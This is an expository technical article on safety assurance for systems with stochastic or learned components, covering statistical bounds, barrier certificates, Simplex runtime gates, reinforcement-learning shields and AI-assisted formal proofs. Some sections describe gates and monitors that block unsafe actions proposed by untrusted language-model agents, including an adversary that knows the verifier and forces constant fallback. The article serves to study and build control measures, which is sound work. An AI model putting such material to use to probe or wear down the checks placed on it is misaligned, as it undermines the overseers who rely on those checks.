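Recording only whether each run passes or fails discards information, because a run that nearly left the safe set counts the same as one that stayed at the centre. Conformal prediction instead uses a score for each run, such as its greatest distance from the intended path. An engineer who simulates 999 runs and sorts the scores can take the 990th smallest as a limit. The next run stays within that limit with probability at least 99%, because its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The engineer doesn't need to know a formula for the distribution of the scores. The same method can bound a predictor's errors, so a planner can add a margin around another vehicle's predicted position.

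The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the 999 old runs and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. Consecutive steps of one run generally don't, and neither do runs under changed conditions. TaxiNet errs far more often on dark images than on bright ones, so a limit computed from runs on bright days would not hold at dusk. A controller that uses the new limit may also steer the system into situations that never occurred in the old runs.

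The 99% is also an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have drawn, and the probability for a particular set can be lower. If the limit is the largest of the 999 scores, the next run exceeds it with probability 0.1% on average. For the set actually drawn, the engineer can have 95% confidence that this probability is at most 0.3%, which is the 3/n bound again. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues reported in *LUCID* that no tool was available for verifying stochastic systems from data in this way.

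### Fitting a certificate to samples

Simulated runs support a claim about the starting states the engineer draws them from. A certificate can cover every state in a region, and several methods now try to learn one from data. But a function fitted to samples will satisfy the certificate's conditions better on those samples than elsewhere.

The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi proposed for control design in 2006, accounts for this. The engineer chooses the best design that satisfies a condition for each of N random samples. If the design has m adjustable numbers and the conditions are convex (any mixture of two acceptable designs is acceptable), then with confidence 1 − β a new sample violates its condition with probability at most

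(2/N) × (ln(1/β) + m)

For 95% confidence and ten adjustable numbers this is 26/N, compared with 3/N for a design chosen before seeing the data.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, apply this to systems with unknown dynamics and unknown noise. Their simplest method draws states uniformly from the safe set, lets the system take one step from each, and records the successors. It then looks for a function h that is negative on unsafe states, is zero or positive on safe ones, and satisfies h(x′) ≥ γh(x) on every recorded transition, for a chosen γ between 0 and 1. If such a function exists, three nested statements follow:

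- with confidence at least 1 − δ over the random samples,
- at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe set, measured by volume, consists of states
- from which the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

The scenario bound first limits the probability that a random state and random noise together violate the condition to α₁α₂. If more than a share α₁ of the states each had a violation probability above α₂, the overall probability would exceed α₁α₂, so the second and third statements hold. The number of samples is

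N ≥ 2/(α₁α₂) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

With α₁ = α₂ = 5% and δ = one in a million, the formula gave 15,053 samples for systems with two variables and 114,253 for one with seven. The number of variables affects the result only through the number of coefficients m, which doubles with each added variable in this family of functions. A system with twelve variables would need about 3.3 million samples.

Most of that work is avoidable. A function h that is 0 on all safe states passes every condition if no recorded successor is unsafe, and no function passes if any recorded successor is unsafe. The method therefore accepts exactly when none of the sampled transitions left the safe set. In that case, the zero-failure bound gives the same nested claim from about 5,500 samples, regardless of the number of variables and without fitting a function.

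Another of their methods fits a stochastic barrier function to many successors of each sampled state and uses the function to obtain a separate probability for each state. In a predator–prey model, for a state near the edge of the safe set, it certified a 30% chance of being safe after the next step, while a simulation of a million successors gave 44%. A sum-of-squares barrier computed with full knowledge of the dynamics certified 0%. The example used 27,164 states with 631 successors each, or about 17 million transitions.

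The methods were also tested in the driving simulator CARLA. For a car holding its speed between 20 and 60 km/h, the simplest method certified 95% of the speeds as safe with 95% probability per step. For a car following another at a distance of 5 to 15 metres, the same method found no certificate, even with α₁ and α₂ at 50%. The barrier method did find one, but its bound on the probability of staying safe for one step averaged only about 84% over the safe set.

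### Repeating a one-step guarantee

Wu and colleagues argue that an operator can reapply the one-step guarantee at every step. They reason that a state's safety depends on where it lies in the safe set, not on how often the system visits it, so as long as the system is in the set, the guarantee very probably covers its current state. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the safety of every trajectory.

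Covering 95% of the safe set by volume gives a 95% probability of being in a covered state only if the system is equally likely to be anywhere in the set. Controllers are built to pull the system towards a few preferred states, so the states are not equally likely.

Suppose that the safe set runs from −1 to 1 and that a controller halves the distance to a set point at 0.95 in each step. A sensor has a blind spot within 0.00001 of the set point, where the system leaves the safe set with probability one half at each step. Everywhere else, the next state is certainly safe. The blind spot takes up a hundred-thousandth of the safe set, so 15,053 random transitions have a 93% probability of including no failure, in which case the method would accept. Its claim would be true by a wide margin, but a run from 0 reaches the blind spot after 17 steps and is almost certain to fail within 30 steps.

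Even if the system never leaves the covered states, the safety guarantee weakens with each step. At 95% per step, the guaranteed probability of safety falls below one half after 14 steps.

The theorem holds for any distribution of states, so an engineer could sample the states that the system visits in operation. Collecting those states requires running the system, and complete runs bound its failure probability more directly. If about 5,500 complete runs finish without a failure, the engineer can conclude, with the same 99.9999% confidence, that a run fails with probability at most 0.25%. One-step sampling remains useful where complete runs are too costly or dangerous, or to search for weak spots in the safe set.

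### LUCID and the need for smoothness

LUCID, a tool presented at AAAI in 2026, also uses only recorded transitions, and aims for a guarantee over several steps for a whole set of starting states. It estimates the expected value of a barrier function after a step from x as a weighted combination of the function's values at the recorded successors. The weights depend on how similar each transition's starting state is to x. The barrier is a sum of sines and cosines, so a linear program can find its coefficients by enforcing the conditions at grid points, with a safety margin for the gaps between them.

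| System | Steps | Grid points | Time | Certified safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving system | 15 | 300 | 1 s | 93.07% |
| Nonlinear system Barr2 | 5 | 108,900 | 4 min 38 s | 63.17% |
| Nonlinear system Barr3 | 5 | 108,900 | 3 min 20 s | 51.63% |
| Car overtaking under neural control | 5 | 343,000 | 93 min 56 s | 53.66% |

The halving system has its usual noise, but here it starts up to 0.5 from the centre, and states 0.9 or more from the centre are unsafe. Its true failure probability over 15 steps is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the certified limit of 6.93% is more than a billion times too high. For the other systems, simulation from selected starting states gave safety probabilities of about 95% to 100%. The size of the grid also grows with the number of variables, a problem that sampling was supposed to avoid.

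More fundamentally, Casablanca and colleagues state that for Barr2 and Barr3, each with 1,000 samples, they certify safety only with respect to the empirical distribution, that is, for the model estimated from the data. To cover the real system, the user has to tighten the conditions by an amount that reflects how wrong the estimate could be. The samples can't supply that amount, because an unknown system might do anything between two sampled states. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, which develops the theory behind the tool, acknowledge that formal reasoning about unknown dynamics is possible only with added information about their regularity. Many earlier methods require a known limit on how fast the dynamics change with the state. The method of Schön and colleagues instead requires a limit on the complexity of the dynamics, which is more flexible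 but no easier to verify for a black box.

### Unlimited runs from finitely many samples

If the dynamics are known and only the noise distribution is unknown, samples can support a much stronger claim. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gave the first PAC guarantee of this kind for runs of unlimited length. It assumes that the dynamics are continuous, the safe set is closed and bounded, and the noise is independent from step to step and takes values throughout a known bounded range.

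The paper proves that, under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains an inductive invariant that holds for every possible noise value. The method therefore first computes such an invariant S, which requires knowing the range of the noise but no samples. It then bounds the probability that a run starting outside S reaches S without first becoming unsafe, after which it stays safe forever.

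The second part uses a function h that is zero or negative on unsafe states and, for every sampled noise value, grows by a factor of γ > 1 in each step outside S. With confidence 1 − δ, a new noise value makes h grow by at least this factor with probability at least 1 − ε. If h grows this way at each step outside S, a run that starts where h is at least β reaches S in at most K steps, because h can't exceed its maximum H. Here K is log(H/β)/log γ, rounded down, plus 1. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

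This avoids uncovered states. Because the equations are known, the method can check each sampled noise value against every state at once, so the bound of 1 − ε applies in every state the run reaches. The number of noise samples is 2/ε × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1), where m is the number of coefficients of h.

The first example has two variables and a disc as its safe set. The largest invariant covers only 10% of the disc, and a worst-case analysis can't certify anything beyond it. With ε = 0.03, 99.9% confidence and a polynomial of degree 4, the method needed about 1,530 noise samples and certified 86.9% of the disc in 179 seconds. Within that region, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe depends on how many steps the system needs to reach S. The bound is 97% for one step and 63% for 15 steps. An earlier method that covers only finite runs multiplies by 0.97 for every step of the whole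 run, so its bound is below 5% after 100 steps.

In nine test systems with up to six variables, the share of the safe set with a guarantee of at least 80% ranged from 19% to 98%, and was always larger than worst-case methods achieved. The method cannot handle Gaussian noise, because the noise is unbounded and so there is no invariant to aim for. High probabilities also require many samples. Raising the bound in the first example to 99.9999% for a start two steps from S would require an ε of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and therefore about 92 million noise samples, each of which adds a condition to the optimisation problem.

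## Verifying the code around an unverified component

A bound from samples applies to one component under one set of conditions, so retraining the component means collecting new samples. Many engineers instead leave the stochastic component unverified and put a safety gate between it and the actuators. If the gate passes only commands that keep the system safe, the system is safe regardless of the component's distribution. The proof then covers a short deterministic program rather than a large neural network.

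### A proof that covers every output

Suppose the component proposes a command u when the system is in state x. If the gate accepts u, it goes to the actuators. If not, a fallback controller supplies its own command, b(x). Let a(x, u) be whichever command reaches the actuators, and let f give the successor. The engineer has to find a set S that contains every start state and no unsafe state, and prove that

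f(x, a(x, u)) is in S, for every state x in S and every possible output u.

This is the induction step for a deterministic system, with u as an extra input. Each pair of a state and an output has exactly one successor, so S is an inductive invariant and the system stays safe indefinitely. The proof does not use the component's probabilities, so it holds however often the component proposes a dangerous command. It also holds if an attacker controls the component, or if each output depends on all the earlier ones, a dependence that would invalidate many statistical bounds.

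The proof must show that every command the gate accepts leads to a state in S, and that the fallback command does so from every state in S. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition, so the proof does not show that the system is useful. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore asks for two sets to bound a system's behavior, one of behaviors it may produce and one of behaviors it must remain able to produce.

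### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) presented the best-known form of this idea, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. An engineer has a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that has not. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, even a person working by hand.

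A sorted list is easy to recognise, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's answer is to check where the command leads instead. At each step,

1. the main controller, which may be complex and unverified, proposes a command,
2. the decision logic predicts the state that would result,
3. if the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command takes effect, and
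4. otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and it serves as S in the proof. It is usually smaller than the safe set. For example, the earlier cart at position 10 with a speed of 3 is in the safe set because it has not yet hit the wall, but it is outside the recoverable set because no brake can stop it in time.

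Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

The proof also depends on how engineers build the system. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the gate or the fallback, both run on time, and the fallback works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible. Engineers can get the first property by putting the verified part on a separate chip, out of reach of operating-system faults. Nuclear regulators have long required something similar. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*,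 Canadian rules require complete separation between a power plant's safety and control systems.

### A stopping distance with a switching delay

Consider a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. A learned component proposes an acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². After a rejection, the brakes take up to 0.4 seconds to act, and the last accepted command stays in force until then. An accepted command can therefore last for T = 0.5 seconds. For a speed v, a proposed acceleration u and a braking rate b, the vehicle needs a distance of

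vT + ½uT² + (v + uT)²/(2b)

The first two terms give the distance travelled before the brakes act, and the last gives the braking distance from the speed reached by then.

| Proposed acceleration | Distance before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| 0 | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| −2 m/s² | 9.75 m | 19 m/s | 36.1 m | 45.85 m |

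The gate accepts a command if the obstacle is at least this far away. At 52 metres it accepts holding speed or slowing down but rejects speeding up.

The proof is by induction on the gate's decisions. The gate accepts a command only after checking that the vehicle can follow it for half a second, then brake and stop in time. At the next decision, the gate accepts the new command if it passes the same check. Otherwise, the gate rejects it and carries out the plan it has already checked. The vehicle therefore never reaches the obstacle, whatever commands the component issues.

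Leaving out the delay would break the proof. If the gate checked only that the obstacle was no closer than the braking distance from the present speed, which is 40 metres, it would accept an acceleration of 2 m/s² at exactly that distance. Half a second later the vehicle would be 29.75 metres from the obstacle and moving at 21 m/s. Even if it then braked, it would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

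Some states have no safe action. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, no gate can prevent the collision, because braking alone takes 40 metres. The gate has to keep the vehicle from entering such states. If the sensors have a range of 30 metres, the gate has to limit the speed to 15 m/s, at which the vehicle travels 7.5 metres before braking begins and 22.5 metres while braking.

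If the gate rejects a random component's output, it can draw again, which wouldn't help with a deterministic component. The proof covers whichever draw the gate accepts. If 10% of draws are unacceptable, independently of each other, three in a row will be unacceptable only 0.1% of the time. But Alpamayo takes 99 milliseconds per cycle, so two extra draws would add about 0.2 seconds to T and 4 metres to the distance needed at constant speed.

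### When the readings or the physics are uncertain

The gate uses measured distances, which may differ from the true ones. If the range sensor is never wrong by more than 2 metres, the gate can subtract 2 metres from every reading and the proof still holds. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a reading is more than 2 metres too high with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Adding this up over the 36,000 decisions in an hour gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. A margin of 3.5 metres reduces the hourly bound to 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, provided that the error is still Gaussian seven standard deviations from the mean.

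Learned perception is much worse than this. A gate that took its heading from TaxiNet would often approve commands for the wrong heading. The gate needs its own readings, and even then the gate and the component may fail together, which affects any estimate of the failure rate.

The environment may also be random. The successor state then depends on a disturbance w as well as on the command, and the obligation must hold for every w. If w has no known limit, the guarantee is again only a probability over a finite horizon, as it was for the halving system with Gaussian noise. The component's distribution is still irrelevant, as long as the chance of a large disturbance does not depend on what the component has done.

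A gate that allowed the taxiing aircraft from the first section to steer only gently at the edge would lower the risk but could not remove it, because even gentle steering sometimes takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha argue in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics, and a Simplex design made for the old dynamics may not work for the new ones. If damage reduces the vehicle's braking from 5 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², holding 20 m/s needs 90 metres instead of 50. A gate that still assumes 5 m/s² would accept that command at 50 metres, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, even though the gate's code worked as proved.

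ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses this gap between the proof and the physical system. The engineer first proves that a model of the controller and the physics is safe. ModelPlex then derives formulas that a monitor can evaluate on measured values, along with a proof that the model allows any step satisfying the formula. A controller monitor checks each command against such a formula before the command takes effect. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the formula is an inequality similar to the one above. A model monitor compares successive measurements with the physical model, and a prediction monitor checks whether a command would remain safe if the physics deviated from the model by a limited amount.

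A model monitor could detect the weak brakes, since the vehicle would lose 1.25 m/s in half a second of full braking instead of 2.5 m/s. But the monitor can detect the weakness only when the vehicle brakes, which may be too late, so the gate needs either a pessimistic braking rate or a brake test at low speed.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft and spacecraft

Aerospace engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a ground collision avoidance system that treats the pilot as the unverified component. It leaves the pilot in control as long as a fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up, would still clear the terrain. The system flies the manoeuvre itself just before it would be too late to work.

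A fallback is harder to design for an aircraft than for a car because an aircraft can't stop in the air. A spacecraft close to another one can't simply stop either, and may have to fall back to a path that drifts clear without thrust. The recoverable set then depends on terrain, fuel or orbital motion, and computing it may take more work than writing the gate.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace runtime assurance from Simplex to flight control and spacecraft autonomy. They report that civil aviation guidance and spacecraft research both put a learned component behind an independently designed monitor with hard limits. In their own company's system, which follows the same division, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against physical limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. They argue that controllability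 has to come from a check that can block an action, which an instruction telling a language model to be careful cannot do.

### Gates for learned components

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the gate from one command to a sequence. An untrusted program, such as a language model, drafts several actions at once. A verifier simulates them and stops at the first one that breaks a constraint. The controller then executes the longest safe beginning of the draft whose cost is acceptable. If no such beginning exists, a trusted optimisation program supplies a single action, and the cycle starts again.

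The applied-safety proposition is that every transition the controller executes meets the constraints, whatever the source of the drafts. The proof is that the controller executes a drafted action only if the verifier has admitted it, and otherwise executes a repair that the verifier has also admitted.

The experiments are consistent with the proposition. A 12-billion-parameter language model violated a home battery's constraints in 98% of episodes when it acted directly, and in none with the gate in place. An adversary with full knowledge of the verifier also caused no violations, but it forced the controller to call the optimisation program at every step, which removed all the time savings. With a non-adversarial 8-billion-parameter model, the system planned the operation of power stations 2.96 times as fast as the optimisation program alone, at 2.1% higher cost.

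So the component's distribution still determines performance, but it has no effect on safety. If the gate rejects most of the component's outputs, the system performs little better than the fallback controller alone and uses more computation. A gate can also improve the performance of a mediocre component. In the battery task, a learned controller acting alone exceeded the reference cost by about seven times as much as it did behind the gate.

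The proof by Zhou and colleagues depends heavily on the explicit assumption that a safe repair exists in every state the system can reach. This may be easy to arrange for a battery, but it is the hardest part of the problem for a vehicle. If the verifier checked only that the vehicle's next position was short of the wall, it would allow moves after which the vehicle could not brake in time. The verifier therefore has to check that the next state is recoverable, and someone has to prove that a safe repair exists in every recoverable state. Zhou and colleagues also assume deterministic transitions, so their proposition covers a random component but not a random environment.

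Zhou and colleagues let a neural network estimate costs but not safety, because they note that an estimation error could let an unsafe action pass. Suppose an action is safe if its score is at least 1, and a network estimates scores to within 0.1. An unsafe action with a score of 0.95 might get an estimate of 1.02 and pass. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would exclude that action, but it would guarantee that all unsafe actions are excluded only if the 0.1 error limit is proven.

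In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) use a learned gate so that their method can be applied more widely. They point out that most guardrails for AI systems respond to danger by refusing to act, which doesn't help a car already in motion. Their guardrail replaces a risky action with a safer one. They train it with reinforcement learning on the AI model's internal representation of the world, so it needs no equations for the physics. In simulated driving and online shopping, it steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance. This evidence is experimental, and there is no proof that every action the guardrail accepts is safe.

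*Safe-SDL (2026)* proposes a gate for laboratories in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. A language model can write a valid sequence of commands that overheats a reactor. The framework describes the safe set by a function h that is zero or positive on safe states, and requires every command to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If the model's command violates the condition, a small optimisation program finds the nearest command that satisfies it.

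For example, a reactor must stay at or below 100 °C, and a command sets its heating rate. With h = 100 − temperature and α(h) = 0.1h, the rate at 80 °C may be at most 2 °C per second. The gate reduces a request for 5 °C per second to 2 and passes a request for 1 unchanged. If the reaction adds 3 °C per second and the strongest cooling removes only 2, no command can hold the temperature at the limit, so the gate can't guarantee safety. The designers would have to prevent the reaction from starting.

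The guarantee also assumes continuous control, whereas laboratory software sends separate commands. If the reactor heats at 2 °C per second from 80 °C and the next check comes after 15 seconds, it reaches 110 °C. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a procedure for each operation, in which the software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the constraints, runs the operation under monitoring and confirms the final state.

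### The falling cost of proofs about code

Until recently, proving even a small program correct took a lot of work. seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale (2025)*. AI systems now write such proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that the task suits language models because a small, trusted proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model's mistake only requires another attempt.

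*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level (2026)* describes a proof about the core of xv6, a small teaching operating system. AI agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. That is 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, although the xv6 proof also covers the bytes of the compiled program. A proof checker checked the proof, so nobody had to read it. People still laid out the plan in detail and worked closely on the specifications.

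The scale grew again in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler. Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that programs starting from 239 entry points exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled processor and operating system. Later that month, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced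 a proof covering a complete program on the more complicated x86 processors that most PCs use.

Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, said in a presentation from Lean (2026), "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." A safety gate is usually much smaller than a library like SymCrypt, so the effort required is becoming a weak reason not to prove its code correct.

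A proof that a gate never crashes is useful, since a crashed gate gives no protection, but it doesn't show that the gate rejects dangerous commands. Proving that requires someone to specify which commands are dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. They describe an AI system that had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the proof checker accepts the claim. A theorem about a gate could be vacuous in the same way if its assumptions ruled out every state in which the gate has to act.

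Engineers can guard against this by keeping control of the specification. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST (2026)*, agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people kept authority over the models and specifications. This is practical for the stopping gate, whose specification is one inequality that an engineer can check by hand. It is much harder for a gate that must keep a car away from pedestrians, because nobody has a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian.

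## Shields that block actions by their risk

A safety gate that accepts only commands with recoverable outcomes rejects every command when all of them carry some risk, as both steering commands do for the taxiing aircraft at the edge. A shield can handle this case by using the system's transition kernel to calculate how likely each action is to end in failure and blocking only the actions that are too risky. Like a gate, it works with any controller, including one that is still learning. Most work on shields comes from reinforcement learning, where a controller may try dangerous actions to learn their effects.

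### Shields that allow no risk

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018. Their classical shield relies on a set W, which contains the states from which some policy can stay safe forever. For an MDP, a program can find W by elimination:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Remove every state in which each action has a possible successor outside the remaining set.
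3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

At runtime, the shield allows an action only if all its possible successor states are in W, and replaces any other action with an allowed one. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, so W is an inductive invariant under the shield, whatever actions the controller proposes.

The shield also never interferes with a controller that is already certain to stay safe. Any action it blocks has some probability of leading outside W, where every policy has some probability of failing, so a controller that would take that action is not certain to stay safe. The shield therefore gives the strongest possible guarantee for whole runs by checking only single steps.

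This method fails for the taxiing aircraft. At the edge of the taxiway, even gentle steering can lead off it, so step 2 removes the edge from W. The only action at the centre can lead to the edge, so step 2 then removes the centre too, leaving W empty.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use a version of the classical shield that still works when no policy is perfectly safe. It allows only the actions that minimize the probability of failure, which can be far stricter than the requirement. In one test, an agent moves through a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, and its probability of falling in must not exceed 0.2. An agent that ignored safety fell in with probability 0.125, so it needed no shield, but the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions.

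### Limiting the risk of each action

Jansen and colleagues proposed a more permissive rule in 2020. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from state s, which a model checker can compute by value iteration. If the controller takes action a and then acts as safely as possible, the probability of failure is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The designer chooses a number δ between 0 and 1, and the delta-shield allows a if

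δ × Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

The shield replaces any action it blocks with one of the safest actions. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0, every action passes.

Heck and colleagues prove with a small example that this rule does not limit the overall risk. The example can be pictured as a robot that twice chooses between a shortcut, which fails with probability 0.1, and a detour, which never fails. The robot must then cross a final stretch that fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The risk limit for the whole run is 0.2.

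| Choices | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 0.1 |
| One detour and one shortcut | 0.19 |
| Two shortcuts | 0.271 |

At both choices V is 0.1, and Q for the shortcut is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows each shortcut because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is below 0.1. The robot stays within the limit if it takes one shortcut but exceeds it if it takes both. With twenty such choices, the shield would allow every shortcut, and a robot that took them all would fail with probability 89%.

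Tuning δ does not solve the problem, because the rule doesn't contain the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the safest first action carries a risk of 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield also allows a first action with a risk of 18%, which breaks the limit. If the safest action carries no risk, V is 0, and any δ above 0 blocks even an action with a risk of one in a billion. In all the tests by Heck and colleagues, a perfectly safe policy existed, so the delta-shield behaved exactly like the classical one. An additive version, which limits the difference between Q and V instead of their ratio, is less strict in such cases but does not guarantee the limit either.

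### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Whether the robot may take the second shortcut depends on whether it took the first, so a shield that enforces the limit has to remember the run so far. Heck and colleagues prove that even a perfect memory is not enough to recover both advantages of the classical shield. They define these as follows:

- A shield is safe if the shielded system fails with a probability no higher than the limit, whatever the controller proposes.
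- A shield is permissive if it never changes the actions of a controller that already meets the limit.

For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state MDP has no shield that is both safe and permissive.

Their MDP for a limit of 0.5 first moves to state L or state R, each with probability one half. In either state, the controller chooses between a safe action, which never fails, and a risky one, which always fails, so there are four possible combinations of choices across the two states.

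| Action in L | Action in R | Probability of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose a run reaches L and the controller proposes the risky action. A permissive shield has to allow it, because the controller may be following the policy in the second row, which meets the limit. The shield also has to allow the risky action in R, by the same argument with the third row. But then the shield also leaves the policy in the last row unchanged, and that policy always fails.

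The limit applies to the probability of failure over all branches, but the shield observes only the branch that the run takes. When the run is in L, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in R. With a limit of 0 this doesn't matter, because every branch must be safe on its own and the shield can check each one separately.

The example also works with a lower limit. For a limit of 1%, the first step could lead to L and R with probability 0.005 each, fail immediately with probability 0.005, and otherwise end safely. A risky choice at either L or R then gives a total failure probability of exactly 1%, and risky choices at both give 1.5%. The theorem holds even if the shield has an exact model and receives the controller's action probabilities at every step of the run. It would not apply to a program that could also inspect the controller's choices on branches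 the run did not take, but that program would be analysing one particular controller rather than providing a shield that works with any controller.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield with a positive limit therefore needs an assumption about the branches outside the current run. Heck and colleagues construct an optimistic shield, whose calculation assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible on all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk on the current branch:

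incurred risk = Σ P(run up to step k) × (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ))

Each term is the amount by which an action raises the lowest achievable risk, weighted by the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows an action if the total is at most the limit minus V at the start. If the controller picks its actions at random, Q is the average over those actions.

For the robot, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it, and the robot fails with probability 0.19. But in the five-state MDP, the allowance is 0.5, and the risky action in either L or R uses exactly that much. The optimistic shield allows both, so it is permissive but not safe. It guarantees only that it never allows a series of choices that no safe policy could have made.

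The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the controller acts as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It adds up how much safer the current run has been than the worst possible one, and allows a risky action only once this total is large enough. It makes the robot take the first detour, which lowers the highest possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19, and then allows the second shortcut. In the five-state MDP it blocks both risky actions, although it could safely allow one of them. This shield always enforces the limit, but it may change a safe controller's actions.

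Saturated shields lie between the two. A saturated shield enforces the limit but could not allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the five-state MDP, one such shield allows the risky action only in L and another allows it only in R. If the controller can randomise, others allow it with probability up to p in L and up to 1 − p in R, for any p from 0 to 1. All of these shields keep the probability of failure at or below 0.5, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer one, so the designer has to decide where the system should take its permitted risk.

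Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every achievable limit, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Their practical method builds an approximation from recorded runs. It starts with the shield that allows only the safest actions, then considers the recorded choices one by one, adding each only if the highest probability of failure that the enlarged shield would permit is within the limit. Every intermediate shield is safe, and the sequence approaches a saturated one. The order of the choices matters because accepting a useless one early can use up the allowed risk and prevent the method from adding a valuable one later.

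An offline version uses an existing log, while an online version learns from the controller's runs as they happen but must wait for a run to end before adding choices to the shield. If it started every run with the same cautious shield and added choices during the run, it would allow the risky action in L on runs that reach L and in R on runs that reach R. Each addition would look acceptable on its own, but the system would always fail.

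### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the grid with the pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that serves requests until its battery runs out. The table gives the results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell for a shield gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

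| Task (number of states) | No shield | Classical | Additive delta | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pit (15) | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management (797) | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task (1,859) | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task (87,000) | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

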